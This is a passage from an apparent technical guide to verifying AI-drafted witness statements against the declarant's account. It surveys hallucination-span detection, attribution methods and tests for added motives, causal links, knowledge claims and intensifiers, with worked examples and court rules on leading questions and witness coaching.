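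| o3, prompted | 43.8% | 63.2% | 51.8% |
| LettuceDetect (large) | 64.9% | 54.0% | 58.9% |
| SOPO | 67.3% | 59.8% | 63.3% |

Marking the exact unsupported words is much harder than detecting that a response contains some. LettuceDetect had an F1 of 79.2% when classifying whether a response contained any unsupported text. On news summaries, the closest of the three tasks to drafting a statement, LettuceDetect marked only 35.5% of the unsupported characters and SOPO 46.2%.

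Performance can also drop sharply on new material. *RAGognizer* (2026) measured how often LettuceDetect scored a random unsupported token higher than a random supported one, where guessing would give 50%. It did so 95.6% of the time on RAGTruth's questions, but only 61.0% and 69.0% on two other sets of questions. Witness statements differ from its training data even more than those two sets do.

### How well people agree on the boundaries

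*SemEval-2025 Task 3* (Vázquez, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest test of span marking so far, a 2025 competition that drew 43 teams. The organisers wrote factual questions from Wikipedia pages in 14 languages and collected answers from 38 language models. At least three annotators then highlighted the unsupported parts of each answer, with instructions to mark the fewest characters that someone would have to edit or delete to make the answer correct.

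The main score was intersection over union (IoU), the number of characters that both sides marked divided by the number that either side marked. If only "severely" is wrong, marking "severely distressed" gives an IoU of 8/19, or 0.42, so this measure is even harsher than span F1.

Agreement among the annotators was 0.87 for Italian but only 0.49 for English. The English figure means, roughly, that if one annotator marked a character in an answer, about half of all the annotators had marked it. Part of the difference arises because more people annotated the English answers, and every stray mark lowers the figure. But Vázquez and colleagues also found that annotators really disagreed about where an unsupported span begins and ends.

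The best system scored 0.65 on English, and the winning scores in other languages ran from 0.53 for Spanish to 0.78 for Italian. The English winner did not outperform the annotators, because the organisers compared systems with the majority vote, which smooths out individual differences. The teams had to find their own evidence, and those that retrieved documents did better. Checking a statement is easier in this respect because the account is already available.

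RAGTruth's annotators were more consistent, agreeing 91.8% of the time on whether a response contained an error and 78.8% on the spans. Anyone labelling a test set of statements should first write down a rule for where a marked span starts and ends. The SemEval rule adapts well to this task. Annotators would mark the fewest words they would have to delete or replace to make the sentence supported. The rule should also keep small words with their phrase, so that everyone marks "in retaliation" rather than just "retaliation".

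### Asking about one relation at a time

People agree more when they don't have to draw the boundaries themselves. Cattan and colleagues' method, QASemConsistency, turns a text into short questions and answers, each covering one relation between an event and something attached to it, such as who did it, to whom, when or why. The procedure has three steps:

1. A trained parser finds the words that name events, including nouns such as "examination".
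2. For each of these words, the parser writes a question and answer for every participant or circumstance in the sentence.
3. A person or a verifier judges whether the source supports each pair. Neutral and contradicted pairs both count as unsupported.

One example is a news summary about "a man who died of measles", when the article said that the cause of death was still unknown. The article supports "Who died? A man" but not "How someone died? From measles", so the error must be in "of measles".

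The employee's third sentence would produce something like this:

| Question | Answer in the draft | Supported by the account? |
|---|---|---|
| Who moved someone? | Dana | Yes |
| Who did someone move? | Me | Yes |
| Where did someone move someone? | To the late shift | Yes |
| Why did someone move someone? | In retaliation | No |

Only the last answer fails, so the check can mark it in the draft. For "She deliberately ignored my request", the pair "How did someone ignore something? Deliberately" fails under a strict standard. "Who ignored something? Dana" also fails, because the account doesn't show that Dana ever saw the email. If every pair for a verb fails, the verb itself is probably unsupported.

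Cattan and colleagues had three people judge each of 3,098 pairs from news summaries, biographies and search engines' answers. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa was 0.72 for the news summaries, 0.78 for the biographies and 0.67 for the search answers. Earlier annotators who marked tokens in the dataset the summaries came from reached only 0.35.

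The questions also exposed errors that token marking had missed. Ten of the 74 summaries had no marked tokens in the earlier dataset but at least one unsupported pair in the new one. On inspection, seven of the ten contained an error, two could be read either way, and the new annotators had made a mistake on one.

Ordinary verifiers can judge the pairs without further training. GPT-4o, the best of those tested, had a balanced accuracy of 75.7% on the news summaries, 82.4% on the biographies and 79.2% on the search answers. MiniCheck scored 70.4%, 78.0% and 76.3%. When a small model rewrote the pairs as plain statements, another verifier's accuracy fell by 3 to 6 points. Cattan and colleagues think the question form makes the relation clearer, although the small model may also have made mistakes in rewriting.

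The method has gaps that matter for characterisation. It doesn't separate an adjective from its noun, so it can't mark "discriminatory" alone in "discriminatory treatment". It also ignores implicit links between events. "John missed the train and arrived late" would get the same pairs as "John arrived late and missed the train", although cause and effect are reversed. The parser scored an F1 of only about 76% on verbs and 72% on nouns, so it will sometimes omit a relation or get one wrong. The annotators could also use common knowledge to fill gaps, so a builder using the method should give the verifier stricter instructions, and should test adjectives and causal links separately.

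*Hallucination Detectives at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (Elchafei and Abu-Elkheir, 2025) describes a related system entered in the competition. The system divides an answer into semantic roles, such as who acted and when, tests each role with an entailment model, and combines the result with a measure of the answering model's confidence.

### Listing spans, then verifying each one

The easiest method to build is a prompt that gives a language model the account and the draft and asks it to list the unsupported phrases. This method usually marks too much. On RAGTruth, GPT-5 found 71% of the unsupported text, but more than two-thirds of the characters it marked were outside the spans marked by human annotators. Some of the excess may come from marking a whole clause when only one word is unsupported. Models from late 2026 are well ahead of GPT-5 and may do better.

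A second step can remove many of the mistaken marks. *MSA at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (Hikal, Nasreldin and Hamdi, 2025) describes a system in which one model lists the suspect spans and three others vote on each. The system won the competition in Arabic and Basque. For a statement, the second model should check each phrase separately, using the full claim and the matched passages, and answer whether anything in the account means the same thing. It cannot check a phrase that the first model never lists, so the first prompt should ask for every doubtful word, and only the second should be strict.

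The program then has to find the listed words in the draft. A model may return "deliberately ignoring" when the draft has "deliberately ignored", and an exact search would find nothing. Hikal and colleagues use fuzzy matching, which accepts the most similar string. But if "severely" appears twice, string matching cannot identify which occurrence the model listed, so the prompt should also ask for the sentence number.

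Models are still less consistent than people at marking exact words, although they cost much less. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) tested them on marking errors in text written from data, mistakes in translations, and propaganda techniques. The models agreed only moderately with skilled human annotators, but made errors about as often as skilled crowdworkers. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026), two rounds of human marking agreed with each other significantly better than any model agreed with the humans. Both people and models agreed more on major errors than on minor ones, and a single added adverb will often look minor.

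### The deletion test

Once a verifier has rejected a claim, the check can find the words responsible by removing them. If the claim passes without a phrase, that phrase was the problem. With *M* as the verifier's score and *t* as its threshold, the rule is:

mark phrase *w* in claim *c* if *M*(*E*, *c*) ≤ *t* and *M*(*E*, *c* without *w*) > *t*

This works well on "Dana moved me to the late shift in retaliation". Removing "in retaliation" might raise the score from 0.15 to 0.98, while removing "to the late shift" would leave it low. The check therefore marks "in retaliation", and it requires no model other than the existing verifier.

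"She deliberately ignored my request" is harder. These scores are invented, with the threshold at 0.5 and "Dana" in place of "she":

| Version of the claim | Score |
|---|---|
| Dana deliberately ignored my request | 0.05 |
| Dana ignored my request | 0.42 |
| Dana did not answer my request | 0.95 |

Removing "deliberately" raises the score a good deal, so that word is clearly unsupported. But the claim still fails, because "ignored" also implies a choice. The test can't delete "ignored", since "Dana my request" is not a claim. It has to replace the word instead, and the natural replacement is the account's own verb, as in "Dana did not reply to my request".

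A lenient verifier creates a worse problem. If it scored "Dana ignored my request" at 0.60, the claim would pass after the first deletion and the check would mark only "deliberately". The reviewer would remove that word, the flag would disappear, and the employee would sign a statement that still implied a motive. Deletion finds added words, but it can't detect that the draft uses "ignored" instead of "didn't reply". The check should show the shortened claim beside the account even when it passes.

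Some deletions also need special rules:

- The check should remove whole phrases. Deleting only "in" from "in retaliation" leaves nonsense, and a verifier's score for nonsense means little. The parser used for QASemConsistency can supply many of the phrases.
- It should never remove "not", "I think" or "about". Without them the claim says something different or stronger, so a change in the score doesn't show that those words were unsupported.
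- If a claim has two faults, no single deletion will make it pass. In "The discriminatory treatment severely distressed me", the check can remove the phrase that raises the score most and then try the others on what remains. Trying every combination would take 255 deletions for a claim with eight removable phrases, while this shortcut takes at most 36.

### Tracing marked words back to the account

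After marking a span, the check still has to show the reviewer the right part of the account. This step, called attribution, looks for the passage that words in the draft are based on. *LAQuer* (2025) describes a method for attributing a span that the reader selects. The system rewrites the span as a sentence that makes sense alone, then searches the source for matching passages, either by prompting a model or by comparing the model's internal representations.

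Attribution can mean two different things, however. The passage that supports a phrase may not be the one that led the AI system to write it. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, in *ContextCite*, look for the second kind by removing parts of the source and measuring the effect on the output:

1. They cut the source into *d* sentences.
2. They remove a random selection and calculate the probability, *f*, that the model would still write the same words. They repeat this with other selections.
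3. They fit a linear model to the results: log(*f* / (1 − *f*)) ≈ *b* + *w*₁*v*₁ + … + *w*<sub>*d*</sub>*v*<sub>*d*</sub>. Here *v*<sub>*j*</sub> is 1 if sentence *j* was present and 0 if it was missing.
4. The weight *w*<sub>*j*</sub> becomes the score of sentence *j*. A high weight means that the output depended heavily on that sentence.

The fitting method sets most weights to zero, because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 rounds of removal were enough for a source with 98 sentences.

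Suppose the employee had added "make it strong" to the account, and the builder treated those words as a removable part. If "severely" became much less likely without them, the instruction was the likely cause. If "in retaliation" depended mainly on "On 6 March she put me on the late shift", the system probably guessed a reason for the shift change. The late-shift sentence would then have a high score without supporting the motive, so a ContextCite score is not evidence of support.

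The method also needs probabilities from the model that wrote the draft, so it won't work on a draft from a commercial assistant that doesn't provide them. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested it on open models. It is more useful for improving a drafting prompt than for checking a finished statement.

### Error-tolerant attribution

Most attribution systems return nothing for unsupported text, which leaves the reviewer to search the account for the passage that the draft distorted. Ernst, Slobodkin and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did That Come From?*, define a task that avoids this. For each sentence of the output, whether right or wrong, the system should return the smallest set of source sentences that a reader needs to judge it. They distinguish five cases, shown here with claims based on the employee's story:

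| Category | Claim | What the reviewer should see |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Dana did not respond | "She didn't reply" |
| Contradiction | Dana replied the same day | "She didn't reply" |
| Near match | I was severely distressed | "I was upset" |
| Expected span | Dana moved me in retaliation | "On 6 March she put me on the late shift" |
| None | The office was short of staff | Nothing |

An expected span is the part of the source where the information would have appeared if the source had contained it. If the draft adds a motive, the expected span is the passage about the act. The reviewer can read that passage to confirm that the declarant gave no reason there.

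To build a test set, trained annotators linked 300 AI-written summaries of interviews and meetings to the transcripts. Their average IoU was 0.47, about the same as for the English answers at SemEval. They generally agreed on the core sentences but not on how much surrounding text to include. An expert who checked a sample judged 94% of the links correct and found that the links covered 91% of what they should have.

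Two experts also sorted some of the unsupported sentences into categories, with a kappa of 0.69. They classed 36% as near matches, 36% as expected spans, 11% as contradictions and 17% as none. A system that points only to supporting or contradicting passages would therefore have no passage to point to for most of these errors.

Gemini 2.0 Flash, the best model tested, reached an F1 of 0.61 on the links, and GPT-4o reached 0.57. A small NLI model that chose the two sentences with the highest entailment or contradiction scores reached only 0.09. A builder can't rely on such a model's score matrix to find the right passage for an unsupported claim.

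Four research students then judged whether 76 summary sentences were faithful to the transcripts. With the human annotators' links highlighted, they took 76 seconds per sentence instead of 108, and their balanced accuracy was 82% instead of 78%. In a smaller test with two annotators, Gemini's links saved nearly as much time, but accuracy was 68% with the highlights and 77% without them. The annotators found Gemini's highlights less focused, and some spread over several paragraphs. A reviewer should therefore have the full account on screen and treat the highlighted passage as a place to start reading.

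Verifiers may also need the full account. When GPT-4o received only the sentences that humans had linked, its balanced accuracy fell from 76% to 68%, although Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, improved from 60% to 68%. When the researchers mixed each transcript with nine others, GPT-4o did slightly better with only the sentences that Gemini had linked than with all ten transcripts.

The links also showed that, in a small sample, 25% of the passages linked to unfaithful sentences contained an idiom, irony or other non-literal language, compared with 9% of those linked to faithful ones. People describing an upsetting event often talk this way. If a declarant says "he bit my head off" and the draft says "he became verbally abusive", the reviewer needs to see the original words to decide whether the draft has gone too far.

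## Finding added conclusions and motives

An added motive usually fits the facts, which makes it hard to catch. The employee emailed Dana, heard nothing, and was on the late shift three days later. Retaliation would explain this, so "in retaliation" reads naturally in the draft. A verifier that accepts whatever a reader would probably infer may accept the motive too.

Some published prompts accept statements that the source document only implies. *FaithLens* (2025) reproduces one for general language models, under which the document need not explicitly support a statement, but the statement "should be strongly implied". In a witness statement, that wording would allow "she knew" and, on a generous reading, "in retaliation".

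Training data can have the same effect. In *Entailed Between the Lines*, Havaldar, Alvari and colleagues (2025) built a dataset of 40,000 claims to teach NLI models to accept what a text implies. In one example, Jeanette tries many times to settle a noise problem with her neighbour, then reluctantly files a complaint. The dataset labels as entailed the claim that Jeanette feels that bad neighbours should be held accountable. She may well feel that way, but a court would want that evidence to come from her.

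Older training sets contain few implied claims. Havaldar and colleagues examined four sets and found that models trained on three of them recognised only 50% to 53% of implied claims as entailed, compared with over 90% of explicit ones. They regard this as a weakness, but the caution is useful when checking a signed statement. The model trained on the fourth set, ANLI, accepted 71% of the implied claims. MiniCheck was also trained on ANLI, so it may lean towards accepting them too.

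### Four forms of addition

It helps to look separately for motives, causal links, states of knowledge and legal conclusions, because each has its own typical wording and needs different evidence. Words that change the degree of a claim, such as "severely", need a different test.

"Deliberately" and "in order to" are easy-to-find signs of a motive, but some verbs also imply one. "She refused to answer" implies that she chose not to answer, which "she didn't answer" does not.

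A causal link connects two events as cause and effect, like "as a result" in the tenant's complaint about the boiler. "In retaliation" links the shift change to the email and also gives Dana's motive, so a search for either causal links or motives should find it. A draft can also suggest a cause without a causal word. Someone who reads "I asked for Friday off and she moved me to the late shift" may infer that the request caused the move.

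A state of knowledge is what somebody knew, noticed or remembered. The obvious words for it are "knew", "realised" and "was aware", but other verbs can imply it. For example, "he lied" implies that he knew the truth.

"Discriminatory" and "negligent" are clearly legal conclusions, but "harassed" and "assaulted" are everyday words that also have legal definitions. Legal conclusions often imply a motive or a cause as well. Calling the shift change discriminatory usually implies something about why Dana made it.

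The first three matter so much because of the rules on trial witness statements. According to Allen & Overy's *Reforms to witness statements*, witnesses must know the facts in their statements personally, either through their senses or because the facts are in their own minds. The employee can therefore say why they sent the email and how they felt afterwards. They can also report what Dana said, but they don't directly know her reasons. The check still needs a source for the employee's own motives, because an AI system can invent those too.

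### Circumstantial inference in summaries of conversations

In *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization*, Ferracane, Lipton and Ramprasad (2024) named this kind of addition. They asked GPT-4 and a smaller model, Alpaca-13B, to summarise conversations, with no instruction about accuracy. The conversations came from SAMSum, which contains short written chats invented by linguists, and DialogSum, which contains natural spoken dialogues. The models are long out of date, but the conversations are closer to an interview than the material in most tests of verifiers.

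Two linguists hired as fact-checkers marked the shortest spans in each summary that misrepresented the conversation or lacked evidence in it. The guidelines allowed common knowledge and logical inference. Agreement between the two linguists' marks was 66.94%, measured by F1. One of the researchers, also a linguist, then sorted the errors by type.

In one conversation, Greg tells Betsy that he has to work late and asks her to pick up Johnny from kindergarten. GPT-4's summary calls Johnny "their son". That is probably right, but neither of them says so. Ferracane and colleagues call such an addition a circumstantial inference, because the conversation contains only circumstantial evidence for it.

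About 23% of GPT-4's summaries contained an inconsistency. Circumstantial inferences made up about 38% of the errors by the two language models, but only 1% of those by BART, an older and smaller model trained specifically to summarise. More than half of BART's errors were logical, such as wrong verbs and mistaken negations. The newer models made fewer errors that conflict with the conversation, so a larger share of their errors was plausible.

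Ferracane and colleagues argue that many circumstantial inferences are reasonable. They draw on the philosopher Paul Grice, who observed that cooperative speakers say as much as the listener needs and no more. For example, Greg doesn't tell Betsy whose son Johnny is because she already knows. They add that the setting matters, since inferring that a patient has diabetes from talk about blood sugar is more serious than inferring a family relationship.

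Grice's principle supports the opposite inference for a witness statement. The employee is speaking to somebody who wasn't there and doesn't know Dana, so if the employee knew why Dana changed the shift, they would probably say so. Their silence is weak evidence that they don't know her reason, and a draft that supplies one fills a gap the employee may have had good reason to leave.

The researchers also tested how well automatic methods could detect the errors. This table gives balanced accuracy for deciding whether a whole summary contained an inconsistency, with a range where they tried a prompt both with and without worked examples:

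| Method | Summaries by older models | Summaries by GPT-4 and Alpaca |
|---|---|---|
| SummaC (simpler version) | 43.3% | 49.7% |
| One direct question to ChatGPT | 72.1–73.0% | 60.3–61.6% |
| One prompt that lists unsupported spans, then a check of each span | 72.2–73.5% | 63.9–64.8% |
| A separate prompt for each type of error, then a check of each span | 73.8–75.6% | 68.0–70.3% |

The direct question asked whether the conversation supported everything in the summary. It did 10 to 13 points worse on the language models' summaries than on those of the older models. The last method gave ChatGPT a definition of one type of error at a time and asked for the shortest spans that matched it. A second prompt asked for a rating from 1 to 5 of how well each span was supported, and only a 5 counted as fully supported.

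The last two methods differ mainly in whether they use one general prompt or several specific ones, so the specific prompts probably account for the gain of about 4 to 5 points. Ferracane and colleagues report a notable improvement on circumstantial inferences in particular. Finding the exact unsupported words remained difficult. The best span F1 on the language models' summaries was 33.2%, about half the agreement between the two linguists. About two-thirds of what the method marked was wrong, and it missed about two-thirds of the unsupported text.

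These figures cover all types of error, and the published examples of circumstantial inference concern family relationships, not motives. The study is good evidence for asking about one type of addition at a time, but it doesn't show how often a current verifier would catch an added motive such as "in retaliation".

### Tests of newer models

Newer models still add interpretations. Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, gave ChatGPT with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Google's NotebookLM up to 300 documents about the dispute over banning TikTok in the United States. They asked questions a reporter might ask. Twelve of the 40 responses contained unsupported material, most of it interpretation rather than invented names or numbers. The tools added claims about what a document was for and what a speaker intended. In one response, ChatGPT presented the possible ban as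 American lawmakers' answer to Chinese policy, a motive that does not appear in the cited document.

Hagar and colleagues think these errors are harder to spot than a wrong name or date, because they sound plausible and fit the story readers expect. Only one person labelled the responses, and the sample is too small to give a reliable rate.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in a larger study, *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces*. They asked three models to explain unusual days in students' phone and activity data. Across 14,922 explanations, the models often described the change correctly but then attributed it to stress, fatigue or social withdrawal without enough evidence. Giving them more data did not reliably help. Telling them to stay within the evidence and to separate observation from inference reduced the problem but did not remove it.

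The task asked for an explanation, which encourages a model to supply a cause, and the models were small, including GPT-5-nano. A person who asks only for a tidy statement may get fewer additions. But the draft still needs to be checked, even if the prompt forbids speculation.

Wu and Shi (2026) provide the most direct evidence on motives in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*. In one of their experiments, an insurance employee called Stephan learns that colleagues have given customers misleading advice, and either keeps quiet or reports it. They had Gemma 4 12B, a small Google model, complete the sentence "Stephan acted this way because he wanted to" 100 times for each version of the story. It gave a hostile motive, such as revenge on the colleagues, in 0% to 1% of completions. In an earlier study with the same story, 8.5% to 16.3% of people's answers gave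 a hostile motive.

When Wu and Shi added one sentence that gave Stephan a grudge, Gemma named a hostile motive in 55% to 93% of its completions. A control sentence about Stephan moving an armchair left the share between 0% and 7%. The incomplete sentence forced the model to name a motive, so these figures don't show how often it would add one to a statement unprompted. But complaints usually describe a quarrel, a refusal or some other reason for bad feeling. A model that rarely suggests malice in neutral stories may suggest it readily in complaints, and a test using only neutral accounts would miss this.

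Flattering motives need checking as well. When Stephan reported the matter internally, concern for others appeared as a motive in 87% of Gemma's completions, compared with 49% of people's answers. If a declarant says "I told the manager about the till", a draft might add "out of concern for my colleagues". The declarant may be happy to sign that even though nothing in their account supports it.

Newer verifiers are better at catching unsupported material in general. In *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) labelled 2,044 sentences from AI-written summaries. They counted a sentence as explicitly supported only if the document implied it and contained an equivalent for every event, relation and state in the sentence. If the document implied the sentence but lacked any of those equivalents, they counted it as implicitly supported. They put sentences that also depended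 on outside knowledge in a separate category.

GPT-5 caught 71% of the unsupported sentences and wrongly flagged about 6% of the supported ones, a figure calculated from its balanced accuracy of 82.5%. The 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck caught only 26%. These scores exclude sentences that depended on outside knowledge, which the general models mostly accepted as faithful. The models may therefore also miss an added "she knew", since it too rests on something outside the account.

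Fewer unsupported sentences got through when Ding and colleagues passed only those that a model labelled as explicitly, rather than implicitly, supported. With GPT-5 and a collection of background pages, under 4% of the passed sentences were unsupported, and the model could still pass over 60% of all sentences. A check on statements can also pass explicitly supported claims and examine the rest more closely.

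Other tests are related to this problem but do not measure it. *LongNovel* (2026) includes causal errors among the eight types it plants in summaries of novels, but its main results combine all eight. GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy on the combined set was between 74% and 81%, depending on the length of the text. *Inferring Latent Intentions* (2026) tests whether a model can infer people's intentions from their behaviour, but a model checking a statement must not make that inference. *Belief in the Machine* (2024) has tasks on what a named person believes and on who knows what, but "she knew" in a statement raises a different question, which is whether someone who was told something in February still had it in mind in March.

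Nobody appears to have published a test of added motives, causes or knowledge in first-person statements. A builder therefore has to make one.

### A separate question for each form

The check can ask four questions about each sentence of the draft and require a quotation from the account whenever the answer is yes:

| Form | Question about the draft | What the quotation must state |
|---|---|---|
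| Motive | Does the sentence give anyone's reason for acting, or say or imply that they acted on purpose? | The same reason or intention |
| Causal link | Does it say or imply that one thing happened because of another? | The connection itself, since the order of events is not enough |
| Knowledge | Does it say or assume that someone knew, noticed or remembered something? | That the person had the information in mind at the time, since having been told is not enough |
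| Legal conclusion | Does it use a term that the law defines for this kind of case, or say that someone broke a legal duty? | The same term or allegation |

The procedure has five steps:

1. A language model answers each question in a separate request, using the whole account and the sentence exactly as it stands in the draft. Working from the full sentence avoids losing a causal link when the splitter divides it into claims.
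2. If the answer is yes, the model copies the relevant words from the draft and the words of the account that state the same thing. If there are none, it returns "none".
3. A program searches the account, without the drafting instructions, for the quotation. If the exact words aren't there, the program treats the answer as "none".
4. In a new request, a model receives the draft's words and the quotation, with the sentences on either side of it. It decides whether the quotation states the point or merely fits it.
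5. The check flags the draft's words if there is no quotation or if the quotation merely fits.

The fourth step is necessary because a model asked for a quotation will often find something. Applied by hand to the employee's draft, the procedure gives these results:

| Words in the draft | Form | Nearest quotation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "deliberately ignored" | Motive | "She didn't reply" | Flag, because the quotation reports silence and not a choice |
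| "in retaliation" | Causal link | "On 6 March she put me on the late shift" | Flag, because the quotation gives no reason for the change |
| "although she knew" | Knowledge | "I'd told her in February that I pick my son up at five" | Flag, because the quotation reports what the employee said and not what Dana had in mind |
| "discriminatory" | Legal conclusion | None | Flag |
| "distressed by this … treatment" | Causal link | "I was upset" | Pass, if the model reads the quotation in context |

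"She knew" is the hardest of these. The quotation is genuine and concerns the right fact, so a model asked only whether the phrase is supported will probably mark it as supported. The third question adds the rule that having been told something is not enough to support "knew", and the reviewer can see why the check flagged the phrase. If the account had included "She said, 'I know you've got your son, but I need you'", the check would pass "she knew".

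The last row could easily become a false alarm if the model did not have the neighbouring sentences, which show what upset the employee.

If the employee had said "she did it to punish me", the check should pass the motive but add a note to ask how the employee knows.

Asking a verifier four questions about each sentence gives it more chances to make a mistake than asking one. In the 2024 experiments, however, separate prompts slightly raised both precision and recall when ChatGPT marked spans in the language models' summaries. Current models may manage all four questions in a single prompt, which a builder can check by running the single prompt and the separate prompts on the same test set.

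That set should include accounts in which someone has an obvious but unstated reason to act badly, since Wu and Shi's grudge sentence had such a large effect. For each account, the builder writes one faithful sentence and a copy with a single addition, such as "to get back at me". Other accounts should state the motive or cause in the declarant's own words, so that the set also includes motives and causes the check should pass. The catch rate and false-alarm rate should be calculated separately for each form. Otherwise, a check could score well overall by catching "discriminatory" every time, even if it hardly ever caught "she knew".

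### Asking the declarant

If the flagged point matters to the case, someone has to ask the declarant about it. The *Appendix to Practice Direction 57AC* (Judiciary of England and Wales, 2020) defines a leading question as one that, expressly or by implication, "suggests a desired answer or puts words into the mouth" of a witness, or information into their mind. "Was it deliberate?" would be a leading question, and so would showing the declarant the flagged sentence and asking whether it is right.

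Simmons & Simmons' *Witness evidence reforms* summarises the rules for interviews under that practice direction. The interviewer should use open questions as much as possible and generally use closed ones only to clarify earlier answers. They should not ask leading questions about important contentious matters, and another person's motive will nearly always be one. They must keep a full and accurate record of the interview.

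The flags in the employee's draft could lead to these questions:

| Flagged words | Leading question | Open question |
|---|---|---|
| "deliberately ignored" | "Did Dana ignore you on purpose?" | "What happened after you sent the email?" |
| "in retaliation" | "Was she punishing you for asking?" | "What do you know about how the shift change came about?" |
| "although she knew" | "She knew about your son, didn't she?" | "Tell me about the conversation in February." |
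| "discriminatory" | "Did she treat you worse than the others?" | "What happened with other people's shifts?" |

Writing such questions in advance for each form is safer than having a language model write one from the flag, because the word "retaliation" is in the model's input and may end up in the question.

The Court of Appeal's judgment in *R v FGD* (2026) (EWCA Crim 918) concerns preparation that went much further than one leading question. The complainant in a rape trial had used a chatbot to prepare for cross-examination, and a download of their phone revealed two documents. These contained a summary of what the complainant had recalled of the night, followed by 24 questions a defence lawyer was likely to ask and suggested answers to them. The trial judge held that this was coaching, that a fair trial had become impossible, and that the case had to stop.

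On 4 June 2026 the Court of Appeal reversed that decision and ordered a retrial. As far as the judges knew, the complainant's main evidence was a police interview recorded years earlier, long before the complainant used AI. The jury could therefore hear an uncontaminated account and compare it with the later answers. The judges also noted that ordinary coaching happens in private, whereas here there was a full record of what the AI "coach" had provided. They did not know what prompts the complainant had given it.

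The judges repeated that nobody may coach a witness by any means, and said that witnesses should be firmly discouraged from using AI to prepare to give evidence. In an extreme case, a court might have to consider excluding the evidence. According to Mondaq's summary, the same principles are likely to apply in civil cases.

The reasoning in *R v FGD*, a case about cross-examination, also applies to drafting. Proctor's *AI witness coaching derails UK rape trial* (2026), an article for Australian lawyers, warns that tidying a witness's draft evidence with a chatbot may produce a document that is no longer the witness's account.

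In the same case, the Court of Appeal quoted a 2005 judgment, *R v Momodou*, which warns that a witness being trained may come to sense, even unconsciously, what is "required of him". A run of questions about Dana's reasons could have that effect on the employee, even if every question is open. The interviewer should therefore ask about the events in order, include points that might help Dana, such as the two other moves, and show the employee the draft only after recording the answers.

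Once the employee has answered, the draft has to stay as close to the answer as it should have stayed to the original account. Under Practice Direction 32, as Fieldfisher's *An Overview of Trial Witness Statement Requirements PD 57AC* quotes it, a statement must distinguish what the witness knows from what is information or belief, and give the source of the latter. These are possible answers to the question about the shift change:

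| The employee's answer | What the statement can say |
|---|---|
| "Nothing. I just saw it on the rota." | "On 6 March I saw from the rota that I was on the late shift." |
| "She said, 'You wanted time off, so now you've got your mornings.'" | Dana's words, with when and where she said them |
| "Sam told me she was annoyed about the email." | "Sam told me that Dana was annoyed about my email." |
| "I think she was annoyed with me." | "I believe that Dana was annoyed with me", followed by the employee's grounds for believing it |

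The check should then run again on the new sentence, with the dated answer added to the account as a separate entry. None of these answers justifies putting "in retaliation" back into the witness statement. Even the second only gives the court Dana's own words to interpret. In a complaint, the employee can use the dates and anything Dana said to argue that the move was retaliation.

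## Finding intensifiers, raised certainty and evaluative words

A draft can overstate an account without adding an event, a motive or a cause. The employee's "I was upset" became "severely distressed" in the draft. A draft might also drop "I think" from "I think two others got moved as well", or change "She didn't reply" to "She ignored my request". Most of each claim still comes from the employee's account, so a verifier may pass the whole claim.

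A draft can overstate an account by adding an intensifier or by dropping a hedge, which is a word or phrase, such as "I think", that lowers the speaker's commitment to what follows. A dropped hedge is harder to find because it leaves no unsupported word in the draft to mark.

### Testing support in both directions

A verifier normally tests only whether the account supports the draft. The two-way entailment test also swaps the texts and asks whether the draft supports the account. Let *a* be the account's wording, *d* the draft's wording of the same point, *M* the verifier's score and *t* its threshold:

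*d* is stronger than *a* if *M*(*d*, *a*) > *t* and *M*(*a*, *d*) ≤ *t*

Anyone who is severely distressed is upset, so the draft supports the account. Someone who is upset may not be severely distressed, so the account does not support the draft. The draft has therefore strengthened the account.

Pavlick and Callison-Burch (2016), in *Most babies are little and most problems are huge*, used the same pair of questions to study what happens when someone adds an adjective to a noun. They distinguish five relations, shown here with their examples and what each would mean for a check:

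| Does the account support the draft? | Does the draft support the account? | Example | What the check should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | "the universe" becomes "the entire universe" | Pass |
| No | Yes | "a dog" becomes "a brown dog" | Flag as strengthened |
| Yes | No | "a solution" becomes "a possible solution" | Pass, with a note that the draft is weaker |
| No | No | "a criminal" becomes "an alleged criminal" | Flag as different |
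| Contradicts it | Contradicts it | "a senator" becomes "a former senator" | Flag as an error |

The one-way test should already flag "severely distressed". Testing in the second direction shows that the account makes the same point more weakly, so the correction is to restore the account's wording instead of deleting the sentence. It also detects a draft that weakens the account. If a witness says "I saw him" and the draft says "I believe I saw him", the one-way test will probably pass the draft, although the witness now sounds unsure.

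The two wordings must cover the same point. The draft's claim "I collect my son at five" matches the account's sentence "I'd told her in February that I pick my son up at five", but does not support all of it because it leaves out the February conversation. The check would therefore wrongly report that the draft is weaker. To avoid this, a language model can first cut the account's sentence down to "I pick my son up at five", as long as it copies the account's words and keeps any hedge.

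### Where the two-way test fails

These scores are invented, with a threshold of 0.5:

| Account | Draft | Account supports draft | Draft supports account | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I was upset | I was severely distressed | 0.12 | 0.93 | Strengthened (correct) |
| She didn't reply | She ignored my request | 0.42 | 0.96 | Strengthened (correct) |
| I think two others got moved | Two others got moved | 0.62 | 0.35 | Weakened (wrong) |
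| She put me on the late shift | She dumped me on the late shift | 0.91 | 0.97 | Same (wrong) |

The third result is wrong because a sentence about what happened does not strictly entail a sentence about what the employee thinks. A lenient verifier may also accept "I think" as enough evidence for the fact. The test would then flag a draft that lowers the employee's certainty and pass one that raises it, so certainty needs a separate comparison.

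"Put" and "dumped" differ only in tone. Both sentences are true if Dana changed the employee's shift, so each supports the other, but "dumped" expresses contempt for how she did it. "She explained" and "she lectured me" can differ in the same way. There is no reason to expect an entailment model to flag such a change unless its training or instructions cover tone.

Negation can confuse a person reading quickly, although the test handles it. If a landlord says "He never paid the full rent" and the draft says "He never paid the rent", removing "full" has made the claim stronger, and a search for added words will miss the change. A good verifier will catch it, because the draft's sentence entails the landlord's but not the reverse.

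### Why an added adjective can seem implied

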